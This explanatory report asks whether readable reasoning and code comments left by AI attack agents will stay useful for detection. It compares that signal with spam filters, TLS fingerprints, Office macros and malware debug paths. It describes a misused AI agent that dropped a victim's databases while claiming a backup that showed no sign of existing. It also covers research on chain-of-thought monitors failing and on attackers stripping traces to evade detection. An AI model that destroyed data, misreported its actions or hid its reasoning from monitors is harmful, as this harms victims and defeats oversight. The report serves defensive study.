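# Will AI attackers keep explaining themselves? Readable reasoning as a detection signal and how long it may last

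## Readable traces of an AI attacker and how a detection signal wears out

Attackers now use language models to carry out whole cyberattacks, and the models tend to leave explanations of their work in ordinary English. Security researchers have started using this text to detect attacks, but they have also published what they look for, where attackers can read it. Several earlier signals for detecting spam and malware became much less effective once adversaries knew about them. Whether the same will happen here depends on who can see the text, what an attacker would lose by removing it, and whether removing it is worth the effort.

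Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, printed part of a script that an AI attacker ran against a victim's database server. The script had the comment "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI is return on investment) above a list of databases, with a note that the data was already backed up elsewhere. Further down, the code printed a message that another database was the largest and should also be dropped. Comments don't affect how code runs, and people seldom write them in throwaway attack scripts. Clark therefore takes them as evidence that a model wrote the code, and urges defenders to use them. Clark found no sign that the backup existed, so the comment is not a reliable guide to what happened. Clark works for Sysdig, which sells detection software and may have an interest in presenting such comments as a detection opportunity.

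An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies tools, instructions and a control loop. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacking campaign in which the model was DeepSeek and the harness was a program called Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent gave the model a command line and a Telegram link to its operator.

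A payload is the code or command that an attacker sends to run on the target. Payload narration is text in the payload's comments and printed messages that explains its steps or aims. Many models also reason in writing before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought (CoT). Payload narration and CoT are both readable traces, meaning natural-language text from a misused agent that shows what it is doing or why. Defenders can search for readable traces with a detection rule, a fixed pattern that security software looks for (YARA rules do this for files). They can also collect these traces with a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do.

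### Who gets to read it

The organisation under attack sees the least. It receives the attacker's requests and payloads but can read them only if it records them. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, says payload narration helps "if you have access to the payloads". Even with that access, the organisation can't see the operator's instructions. Clark had more than 600 payloads but could not see the agent's prompt or configuration.

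The company that runs the model may see the whole conversation, including the chain of thought (CoT). It can use a CoT monitor, which is a person or a second model that reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In the tests behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, though that system looks for misbehaviour by the model itself more than for criminal customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing the conversations.

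Outsiders see much less of the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed developers' practices and found that OpenAI gave users summaries instead of the raw text, while Anthropic's practice varied by model, with its Fable and Mythos models leaving the reasoning out by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, declined in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to recommend publishing the raw reasoning because public scrutiny might push developers to tidy it up, which would make it less useful to monitors.

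Investigators also sometimes find the attacker's own files. In the DeepSeek campaign, the agent started a file server in its operator's home directory, where Unit 42 found session logs, target lists and passwords for online services. Such logs can show why an agent dropped one target and moved to another, but investigators find them by luck, and often too late to stop anything.

That campaign also shows how much the three views can differ. The operator had set OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to limit the storage of responses, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations. The setting did not affect OpenAI's own records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that, before Unit 42 shared any findings, it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. Anyone who claims that a trace has faded therefore needs to specify who can no longer see it.

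### How a signal loses strength

The strength of a signal is a ratio of two shares, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

P(trace | malicious) / P(trace | benign)

The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious cases that carry the trace divided by the share of harmless cases that carry it. In an invented example, 60% of malicious scripts and 2% of harmless ones have explanatory comments, so the ratio is 30. A defender who sees the comments should multiply the prior odds of an attack by 30. If there was one malicious script for every 1,000 harmless ones, the odds rise to 30 to 1,000, or a probability of about 3%. So even a strong signal can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

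The denominator of the ratio depends heavily on where the defender is looking. A honeypot has no ordinary users, so almost nobody honest leaves anything there, while a software company's servers run commented scripts all day.

The signal weakens if attackers stop leaving the trace or if honest users start leaving it. In the example, if the share of malicious scripts with comments drops from 60% to 6%, the ratio falls from 30 to 3. If the share of harmless scripts with comments instead rises from 2% to 10%, the ratio falls from 30 to 6, even though attackers have changed nothing. If both shares change, the ratio falls to 0.6, and comments become slight evidence that a script is harmless.

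The harmless share will probably climb, because honest programmers are adopting the same tools. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found a higher ratio of comments in files written by AI than in files written by people. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, across a million open-source repositories. The share with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying (2026), which keeps an index of coding agents, found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests at the start of December 2026. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, and both miss agents that leave no mark.

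By contrast, *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used detectors and found that the share of machine-written comments stayed roughly stable over the years in the projects examined, while the share of machine-written code fell in most of them. These trends seem at odds with the growth in declared agent use, and they may reflect the detectors more than the code.

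As more legitimate users adopt AI, some readable traces should lose much more of their value as signals than others. Heavy commenting is becoming normal, but a comment that ranks someone else's databases by the profit in destroying them is still unusual, although authorized security testers may produce something similar. Statements of purpose are also valuable because actions alone are often ambiguous. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a scheduled task, which may help malware survive a restart or may be routine automation. A stated aim can show which it is, provided the statement is genuine. Morin wonders how soon attackers will learn to fake the marks that models leave in attack scripts to mislead defenders.

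A signal's half-life measures how quickly it disappears from attacks. It is the time in which the share of malicious cases carrying the signal falls by half. If the share falls from 80% to 20% in twelve months, it has halved twice, so the half-life is 12 / 2 = 6 months. This calculation assumes a steady decline, but attackers might change their behavior suddenly after a widely read report. It also leaves out honest users. If their habits change so that they produce the same signal, it can stop distinguishing them from attackers even if its half-life is very long.

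If defenders find attacks only by searching for readable reasoning, every attack they find will contain it. The signal will therefore not seem to fade, even if many attacks without readable reasoning go undetected. Defenders can see the decline only in attacks they discover by other means.

### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it writes by habit

Some traces may be much harder to remove than others. This idea comes from AI safety research, where the concern is a model that misbehaves by its own choice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it may tend to do so on easier ones even when it doesn't need to.

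The need comes from the Transformer, the design that nearly all leading models use. It produces each new piece of text by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers, so one pass has room for only so many steps in sequence. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through text the model has already written. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to run through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. People can read it by default because the models learned from human writing.

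Reasoning that a model writes out by habit offers no such assurance. Korbak and colleagues still think it worth reading, because models that cheat on a task have often revealed it in their reasoning. This is partly because training has mostly rewarded the final answer rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. But they concede that nobody knew how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from habit. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, which matters for cyberattacks because many use old flaws and default passwords.

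A task that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may not require written reasoning from the next model. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor. The time horizon is the length of problem that a model gets right half the time.

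Even a model that needs to reason in writing may not write down the revealing part. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats writing it down as only the first of five conditions for monitorability. The text must also be readable and match the computation behind the answer. A monitor must catch the harm, and it must do better when it sees the reasoning than when it sees only the actions.

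Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the gap directly. They gave models difficult medical cases, kept those where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning, and then varied single facts about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. For example, a model might need to write out a conversion of laboratory values but account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues used fairly small models and harmless tasks, and they expect monitoring to succeed when the behavior being monitored itself requires many consecutive steps of reasoning. Similarly, an attacking agent may have to write out how to get into a system but never write why it chose that system.

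Korbak and colleagues do not discuss attack code, but this report extends their distinction to payloads. A trace is required if the attacker would lose function or performance without it, and habitual if it appears by default and the attacker could drop it with little loss. Comments in a payload look habitual, since the target machine ignores them. A ransom note is required, because a victim who cannot read the demand will not pay, but it is weak evidence of an AI because human criminals write ransom notes too. Printed messages are harder to classify. An agent reads the output of its own payloads, and a label on each result may help it choose the next step, but it is unclear how much worse it would do without the labels.

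A hard attack may require pages of reasoning, but none of it has to reach the victim's machines. It stays with the model's provider or on the attacker's own computer. The victim therefore probably has to rely mostly on habitual traces, which are the ones an attacker can most easily do without.

### The argument from older signals

The expectation that these traces will fade is an argument by analogy with spam and malware. It has three premises:

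1. Adversaries learn of the signal.
2. Removing it is cheap.
3. They gain by removing it.

If all three premises hold, the share of attacks that carry the signal should fall. Spam filters and older malware provide the longest records for testing these premises, and the AI-driven attacks of 2026 provide the most direct ones.

Sysdig's publications mostly establish the first premise, but an operator who hands an attack to an agent may never read the payloads, and so may know that models generally explain themselves without noticing that this one does. The second premise holds for habitual traces but not for required ones. The third depends on whether defenders read payloads. If nobody at the victim's end does, comments don't hurt the attacker and there is no reason to remove them. Some operators do care about traces. The one in the DeepSeek campaign switched off attribution settings in the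 coding tools and emptied directories after use, although the agent then put the session logs on an open file server.

The analogy also leaves out the model's developer. Most payload narration is a by-product of how a company trained its model to write code, and any new release can change that for reasons unrelated to crime. If attack scripts carry fewer comments a year after Clark's report, attackers may have reacted to the report, or they may have moved to a model that comments less. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the scripts with the code that the same models wrote for honest users over the same months.

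## Spam filters: which rules spammers defeated and which kept working

Spam signals are unusually easy to follow over time because filter makers published many of their rules where spammers could read them, and researchers later ran the same rules over years of stored spam to see which had stopped working. Spammers stopped using roughly half of the tricks the rules could detect. Some others became more common after the rules appeared, and filtering as a whole kept working.

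### Scoring a message by its words

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending six months writing rules to catch individual suspicious features of spam. A rule that flagged messages containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and 1.2% of the ordinary mail, a likelihood ratio of about 66. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages.

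Graham then wrote a program that counted words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. It gave each word a spam probability:

s / (s + h)

Here s is the number of times the word occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages. h is the same ratio for ordinary mail, except that Graham doubled the count to make false alarms rarer. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in 4,000 ordinary ones, s is 200 / 4,000 = 0.05, h is 10 / 4,000 = 0.0025, and the word's spam probability is about 0.95. The program kept each word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

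For each new message, the program picked the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them. With only two words, of probabilities p and q, the formula is:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. With both words and no other evidence, the combined probability is 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%, above the 90% at which Graham treated mail as spam. The formula assumes that the words occur independently, which these two surely don't, so the true figure would be lower. The filter still missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no innocent ones, though Graham tested it only on personal mail.

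The same arithmetic shows how a spammer could beat the filter. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the message is spam, and a word with a probability of 0.01 exactly cancels it. Adding one such innocent word to the message above lowers its score to 97%. Adding two lowers it to about 25%, and the message gets through. Graham saw this happen by accident when he received a spam message containing "perl", "python" and "morris", the name of a friend.

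To do this on purpose, a spammer would need to know which words are innocent for a particular reader. Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, partly because spammers would find such filters hard to tune against. Big mail services were easier targets. Spammers opened accounts there, sent themselves test messages until one got through, and soon learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

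The services responded by training their filters on more recent mail. Microsoft's Hotmail had trained its first filter on mail from 20 users and then didn't update it for many months. By 2007 it was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. Individual words could therefore become much less useful for detecting spam within weeks, but counting words remained useful.

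### What became of the published rules

SpamAssassin is a free filter with public code. Its developers write tests for particular features, such as a misspelt drug name, and each test that matches adds points to the message's score. A message counts as spam if its score passes a threshold, usually 5. The first premise of the argument from older signals is that adversaries learn of the signal. Spammers could easily do so here, because anyone could read the tests.

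In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb used these tests to measure how spam changed. They ran SpamAssassin on spam messages from the SpamArchive project and tracked the share that matched each test from month to month. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the work on mail received in South Africa. They report that the original study covered 495 tests and 38,889 messages a month.

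Pu and Webb sorted the resulting curves into three groups. They called a trick extinct if its share fell to or near zero, co-existing if its share stayed steady through the end of the study, and complex if its curve swung widely or mixed several patterns.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
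| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

The two studies agree on extinction but differ a lot on how many tricks survived. Irwin and Friedman used a much smaller collection, 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007, and a newer version of SpamAssassin with many different tests. They also had to set their own cut-offs, because Pu and Webb had not published theirs. Those cut-offs count a test that hardly ever matched as extinct, so the 51% extinction figure probably overstates how many working signals spammers eliminated. The average message in their collection still matched nearly nine tests, which suggests the filter could lose some of them and still work.

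HTML obfuscation uses a message's formatting code to disguise words from the filter while the reader sees them normally. Pu and Webb saw the trick rise in 2003 and decline slowly from the end of that year, and they credited the filters for the decline. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) checked this explanation against SpamAssassin's release history in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They found that tests for the trick first appeared in version 3.0.0, in 2004, and took this as support. But the decline began before that release, so the release can't have started it.

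Filters at the large mail services are a more likely cause. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used numeric HTML codes in place of ordinary letters. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had vanished from Hotmail's spam. Over the same period, the share of that spam that broke up words with invisible comments or other tags grew from 7% to 15%. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

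Guerra and colleagues also compared how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin began testing for it. They used 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, apparently from a different archive than Pu and Webb's, and six releases of the filter. These are some of the largest changes they found in each direction:

| Feature of the message | Year of the release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
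|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a name made from its numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The first three are habitual traces. A spammer loses nothing by writing a valid date, and a better mailing program would do it automatically. Pu and Webb had also found that spammers kept using illegal characters in the subject line, though these look just as easy to drop. The trick declined only after 2008. Guerra and colleagues suspect that some outside condition kept it in use but don't say which.

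Five of the ten surviving rules listed concern the greeting a computer sends to introduce itself when delivering mail to another. Spam probably matched these rules more often over time because spammers were moving to botnets, networks of infected computers, many of them in people's homes. Spammers can fake the greeting, so the difficulty of changing it doesn't fully explain why they left it alone.

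A rule's decline is harder to interpret than its survival. Developers write a test for a trick when the trick is common, so the trick's share of spam would often fall afterwards even if no spammer had read the test. Guerra and colleagues found that every release except the oldest worked best on spam from the year before it came out. They think spammers adapted as soon as each release appeared. But developers had built the tests from spam they had already seen, so the tests would fit the previous year's spam best even if spammers had not adapted.

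### Why some rules kept catching spam

In 2005 SpamAssassin's developers discussed how long a rule could stay effective once it was public. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) tracked one rule through mail received between January 2004 and May 2005. It checked for a particular format in the boundary, the string of characters that separates the parts of an email. The rule matched 17.5% of the spam in a large collection and none of the legitimate mail.

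The rule entered SpamAssassin's public code in May 2004 and went out in a release that September. It worked about as well as before during the four months when it was only in the public code. It weakened a little after the release but still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. The author chose this rule to show that some very successful rules can last, so it is weak evidence about typical rules. But it shows that a signal can keep working for a year after publication.

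jmason.ie offers two guesses about why. Many spammers may have used pirated copies of bulk-mail programs and been unable to get updates. SpamAssassin may also have been a minor target compared with the many users behind AOL's filters. If so, the rule lasted because the other two premises failed: removing the signal was hard for those spammers, and they had little to gain from it.

The boundary format is one of the closer parallels to payload narration. The mailing program produced it, and the spammer may never have noticed it, just as a model may add comments that its operator didn't ask for and doesn't read. The parallel is imperfect because the operator of an AI agent can change its instructions or switch to another model, while someone with a pirated mailing program was stuck with its output.

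Other spammers found ways around some of Hotmail's techniques within a week of deployment, even though those techniques had worked well on years of stored mail. Hotmail's vast number of users gave spammers a strong reason to adapt, and they could easily test whether their messages got past the filter by opening an account.

At any given time, therefore, some spammers had adapted much more than others. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's 2009 release was the best match for 60% of the spam from 2010, while the 2007 release was the best match for more than 15%. They suggest that some senders still relied on old bulk-mail software or believed in their old techniques. The 2007 release's share had also grown again by 2010, possibly because spammers had returned to an old tactic after noticing that the newer release was worse at catching it.

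They also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. One group, 36% of the collection, mostly escaped the releases from 2002 to 2005, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught nearly all of it. Messages of this type still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study. Many senders had apparently not reacted to a filter that had been able to catch them for about three years.

Some spammers changed within days and others never changed, so a single half-life for a spam signal would average over both groups. Guerra and colleagues criticise research that treats spammers as one evolving opponent. They suggest combining old and new filters, because old spam may start getting through again if filter makers follow only the newest tricks and drop their old tests.

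### What a spammer loses by changing

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. It extended a word-counting filter to deal with adversaries who adapt to the filter to get their messages through. Bhuthegowda's *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018) describes the work as a formal account of such adversaries.

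The spammer's side of the game comes down to a simple product:

replies = messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who respond

Graham put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best. Suppose a spammer sends 100 million messages, the filter lets 10% through, and 15 in every million recipients respond. The spammer gets 150 replies. A blander message might get past the filter 30% of the time, but if only 3 in every million recipients respond to it, the spammer gets 90 replies. In this invented case, the original message brings in more replies even though the filter blocks more copies of it.

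Graham expected the sales pitch to be the spammers' weak point, because they had to include it and couldn't disguise it, though they could disguise almost anything else. He predicted that filters would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, that few people would respond, and that spammers would eventually stop sending it.

Filtering drove out many of the spammers who sent sales pitches. Brunton writes in *Spam* that more sophisticated criminals replaced them and used email for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords and other details), credit card scams and spreading malware. A fake bank notice doesn't have to look like an advertisement. Spammers needed a sales pitch only while they had something to sell. Likewise, a trace that an AI attacker needs today could become unnecessary if the aim of the attack changes. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *Is Email Business Dying?*, later examined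 fifteen years of spam and concluded that the business was changing rather than dying.

### From the message to the sender

Each round of changes also creates work for filter makers. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster looked for evidence that would be harder for spammers to change than the text. They studied more than 10 million spam messages received over 18 months at a "sinkhole", a system that collects spam. They examined which address ranges sent the most spam, how long each machine kept sending it and whether blacklists already included its address.

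Spam was changing quickly around 2006, but it wasn't clearly getting harder to filter. When researchers ran old and new learning filters on old and new mail in the years around 2006, they found no material difference in performance related to the age of the mail. Ramachandran and Feamster argued in a presentation of their work that spammers can change a message with little effort, while filter makers have to keep updating their filters. Feamster went further in a 2006 Georgia Tech news release, which described content filters as "fighting a losing battle". That seems too strong, given how the filters performed on newer mail.

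The two kinds of evidence also overlap. Graham's filter already used message headers, which contain server names and other details of how the mail travelled. He guessed that spammers would find the headers even harder to disguise than the text.

Sender evidence also has a weakness, because spammers could change address, often for little money. A blacklist blocks mail from addresses known to send spam, but most blacklists updated only once an hour. Some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was blocked, then moved to another. Others rented infected home computers, which one botnet operator offered for $3 a month each.

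Authentication lets the receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names, such as a bank's. One such system, SenderID, came out in 2004, and at first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and sent authenticated spam from them, so passing the check didn't show that a sender had good intentions.

Sender authentication was useful mainly because it let filters judge a domain by its past behavior without the risk that someone else was using its name. A spammer could authenticate a new domain but couldn't give it a history of mail that people wanted. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate email complied with SenderID. Spam by then made up as much as 80% of all email, but content filters, blacklists and sender checks together kept all but a small fraction of it from reaching users.

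## Malware: network fingerprints, document macros and debug paths

Malware analysts have used many signals that attackers could read about, and three of them fared very differently. In late 2018, web bots began disguising a network fingerprint that defenders had relied on for years. Criminals largely gave up malicious Office macros after Microsoft announced it would block them. But in 2026, more than a decade after they began searching, analysts were still finding folder names that malware authors had accidentally left in their programs.

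### The first message of an encrypted connection

Most websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Before the encryption starts, the visitor's program sends the server a readable message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) the program supports. The lists and their order depend on the software, so a server can often distinguish a Python script from Chrome without decrypting anything, even if the script identifies itself as Chrome.

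A TLS fingerprint is a short code calculated from these lists. The security researcher Ivan Ristić described the idea in 2009, and in 2017 Salesforce released a method called JA3, which many security products adopted. For years attackers seemed to ignore fingerprinting. Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Messing with Encryption Traffic to Evade Detection* quotes a 2015 talk by Lee Brotherston, who had examined malware and found that it never really changed its fingerprints.

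That changed in early September 2018, when some bots began to randomize their lists of cipher suites. Akamai, which delivers web traffic for large companies and sells protection against bots, reports the effect in *Bots Tampering With TLS to Avoid Detection*. In August 2018 it saw 18,652 distinct fingerprints worldwide and no sign of tampering. The count reached 255 million by the end of October and 1,355,334,179 by the end of February 2019. Akamai calls the last increase a rise of nearly 20%, but by its own figures the count grew more than fivefold.

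The bots included scrapers, which copy a site's content, and many of them targeted airlines, banks and dating sites. Much of the randomized traffic consisted of attempts to log in with stolen passwords.

The number of fingerprints could have surged without a similar rise in the number of attackers, because a single tool can produce millions of fingerprints by reordering its list of cipher suites for every connection. A list of only ten suites has 3,628,800 possible orders. Akamai traced the tampering with high confidence to one Java-based tool. Akamai's figures aren't enough to calculate a half-life, because they don't include the share of bots that still had their old fingerprint.

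Randomizing a tool's fingerprint stopped defenders from recognizing the tool, but a fingerprint that nobody had seen before was itself suspicious, because a few fingerprints from common browsers and operating systems accounted for much of the ordinary traffic. Moshe Zioni, Akamai's director of threat research, told Dark Reading of a "strong correlation between randomization and malicious activity".

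### What defenders used after the fingerprints changed

Defenders kept the TLS fingerprint but relied on it less. In *Him of Many Faces*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied 36 billion requests made to 14 commercial websites in the first half of 2021, using a detection system from the security company F5. The system combined the TLS fingerprint with hundreds of other features, such as the visitor's network address and mouse movements. A slower version used thousands of features, including the past behavior of each device and user.

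Wu and colleagues also compared browser fingerprints, which describe details such as fonts and graphics. Only 1.6% of the distinct fingerprints appeared in both malicious and ordinary traffic. However, F5's own system classified the traffic. A bot that imitated a real browser well enough to fool that system would have counted as an ordinary visitor, so the true overlap may be larger.

On 20 January 2023, Google's Chrome began to shuffle its TLS extensions for every connection, which further weakened JA3 as a side effect. There are about a trillion possible orders, so practically every connection got a new JA3 fingerprint, as Foote, Kumar and Woodson explain in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*. The purpose, according to Adrian (2022) in *Intent to Ship*, was to reduce "potential ecosystem brittleness", because if servers came to expect one fixed order, Chrome's developers would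 find it hard to change anything later.

The update also ruined the signal that bots had created by randomizing their fingerprints, even though attackers had changed nothing. Never-before-seen fingerprints had been very rare among honest visitors, but after the update most users of the latest Chrome had one, so the likelihood ratio fell.

A newer method, JA4, sorts the extensions before calculating the fingerprint, so their order no longer matters. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) presented it as part of a replacement for JA3. In traffic data from the security company CHEQ, a single JA4 fingerprint for Chrome 144 covered 39,894,618 different JA3 fingerprints. Too much variation was suspicious in 2019, but the same data showed that JA3 can now help detect programs that vary too little. A real Chrome now changes its extension order all the time, so a program that claims to be Chrome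 and always sends the same order is probably an impostor.

JA4 has also needed fixes. The network-monitoring company ntop found that one Safari browser produced two JA4 fingerprints, depending on whether it was resuming an earlier connection. According to ntop's *Is JA4 Now Obsolete?*, the company's software can now ignore the TLS extension that caused the difference. Cloudflare still offers customers both JA3 and JA4, according to its documentation page *JA3/JA4 fingerprint*, updated in August 2026.

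JA4 works best against simple bots. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained a program to separate bots from ordinary users in a public collection of JA4 fingerprints, and it classified 98.6% of the test records correctly. That figure is hard to trust because they labelled a record as a bad bot if its application name contained the word "bot", and then included the application name among the program's inputs, so the program could partly infer the label from the name. They don't expect the method to catch a bot that drives a real browser, because such a bot sends the browser's own Client Hello.

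Many AI agents browse the web in just this way. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six of them to test websites, along with older automation tools and human visitors. They then trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit:

| Evidence available | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
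| TLS fingerprint and network address | 81% |
| Browser details | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

The TLS fingerprint alone identified OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent every time, because the agent ran in OpenAI's uniform cloud environment. Agents on a user's computer mostly had the same fingerprints as the ordinary browser there. The 99% figure may not hold elsewhere, since all the local visits came from two Linux computers and the classifier had trained on visits from the same tools. Existing defenses also failed to stop some agents that could be identified. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running the same Claude model, got past every defense in the test.

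Some of the agents had a stealth mode, which often made them easier to detect. One reported a permission setting that isn't part of the web standard. Another connected from data-center addresses with a bad reputation, although the same product's normal cloud mode mostly used home internet addresses. These agents failed to keep the details they changed consistent with all the other visible ones, as an agent in disguise has to.

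### Macros and Microsoft's block

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. For years criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and tried to persuade recipients to switch them on. The two most important types were VBA macros, which work across Office, and the older XL4 macros, which work only in Excel.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* tracked their decline. Proofpoint sells email security, and its researchers group malicious emails into campaigns. The number of campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. If the fall was steady, the half-life follows from the 34% that remained:

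halvings = log₂(1 / 0.34) ≈ 1.56

half-life = 8 months / 1.56 ≈ 5.1 months

This only approximates the half-life defined earlier, because Proofpoint counted campaigns and did not give macros' share of all malicious email. The numbers were also small. Proofpoint's Sherrod DeGrippo counted just under 70 VBA campaigns in October 2021 and slightly more than 21 in June 2022 (Dataconomy, 2022), which implies a half-life of about 4.6 months for VBA alone.

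The fall was also uneven. Use of XL4 macros spiked in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware ran more campaigns that month. Several groups caused a slight rise in the use of VBA macros in March and April. With so few campaigns, one active group could change the estimate noticeably.

Attackers switched to other file types that could get around Microsoft's block. Campaigns using Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%, and the combined number using shortcuts or container files, which bundle other files together, rose by nearly 175%. Victims still received malicious attachments, so a defender who counted only macros would have wrongly concluded that the situation had greatly improved.

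This decline followed Microsoft's decision to block macros by default and was not caused by a detection rule. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block XL4 macros, and in February 2022 that it would do the same for VBA macros in files from the internet. Office had already been warning users about macros from the internet since 2016, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Temporary Rollback of Macro Blocking Feature*. Users could dismiss the warning with one click, and enough of them did that criminals kept using macros.

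The timing suggests that some of them moved before they had to. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022) dates the start of the VBA block to an April release, midway through the last few months of Proofpoint's data. Microsoft temporarily suspended the block in July, after the data ends. Attackers evidently took the announcement seriously, though Proofpoint can't distinguish those who planned ahead from those whose macros had stopped working.

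The decline continued in 2023, when IBM found 93% less spam with VBA macro documents than a year earlier and almost none after late March. IBM measured email volume rather than campaigns, and a single large sender can shift volume, but two companies using different measures found the same steep drop.

Macros were a required trace, in the terms used for AI agents, while criminals depended on them to run their code. Once Microsoft took away that function, criminals stopped using macros and the trace disappeared. A required trace can last for many years and then fade within months if something outside the attacker's control changes.

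### Folder names in finished malware

Programmers who use Microsoft's development tools often create a program database (PDB) file, which helps them find bugs. The finished program can then contain the file's location on the programmer's disk, including folder names. This PDB path doesn't affect what the program does, but like the comments in AI-written malware, it can describe the code in ordinary words.

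Miller (2019), in *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, surveyed these paths for the security company FireEye. Miller searched more than 10 million samples and found that many malware authors name their projects after what the malware does, using words such as "backdoor", "dropper", "keylog" and "trojan". In one operation, attackers disguised their malware as software from the computer maker Asus, and a sample's path showed that they had named the project "AsusShellCode" (shellcode is a small piece of attack code).

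Some paths also revealed details about the malware's developers, such as account names or folder names in Chinese or Thai. A path through a personal desktop folder suggested that the program didn't come from a professional software company, because those companies' build servers usually leave different kinds of paths.

But most malware had no PDB path. Miller surveyed about 2,200 malware families and a couple of million other samples, and found paths in about 5% of the malware. The survey covers only one point in time, so it gives no rate of decline. It also doesn't show how many authors had removed a path and how many had never produced one.

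Debug paths are weak evidence by themselves, because honest programmers leave them too. In a second article titled *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, Berninger (2019) trained a classifier on about 50,000 distinct paths. It caught 89% of the malicious files, but at least half the files it flagged were harmless. Berninger reports an overall accuracy of 87%. If all these figures describe the same test files, the classifier flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.89 / 0.13, or about 7, far below the 66 of Graham's "click" rule.

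Some individual words were better indicators of malware. In Berninger's data, 89% of the files with the folder name "WindowsApplication1", a default in Microsoft's tools, were malicious. Presumably many malware authors keep the default name, while companies rename their projects before releasing them.

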